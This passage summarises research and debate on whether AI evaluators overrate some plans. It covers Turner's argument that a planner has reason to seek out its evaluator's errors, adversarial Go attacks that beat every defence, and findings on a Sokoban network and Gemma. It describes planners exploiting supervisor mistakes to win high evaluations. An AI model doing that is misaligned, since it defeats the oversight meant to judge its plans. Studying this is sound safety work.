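Since 2022, the Go experiments have added support for the premise that evaluators overrate some plans. The 2024 result on heavy-tailed errors showed that the harm this does depends on how rare very large errors are. Turner's claim that an agent has a reason to seek such errors holds if the agent understands its evaluator and aims for high evaluations, but planners that do neither can also suffer from overestimation. In 2026, Chang and colleagues reduced overestimation by making the evaluator more pessimistic while the planner still searched for high scores.

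No one yet knows whether an evaluator can be secure against an equally capable planner. The attackers in the Go experiments defeated every defence, but they could practise against a fixed copy of their opponent, and an evaluator that kept learning might do better. In another debate about AI supervision, Paul Christiano asked why a planning AI should learn to handle situations beyond its training while the AI supervising it doesn't. Turner would reply that the planner only has to find one mistake in the supervisor's evaluations.

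Turner's claim that values needn't withstand every input holds for weak or missing rules, but not for values with the wrong target. Later research on trained networks is consistent with parts of his account. In the Sokoban network, competing routes suppress one another without scores that match the training reward, and Gemma's preferences change with the character it plays. But Turner's alternative depends on the assumption that an agent that can predict its own thinking would avoid plans that fool it, and neither experiment tested this.
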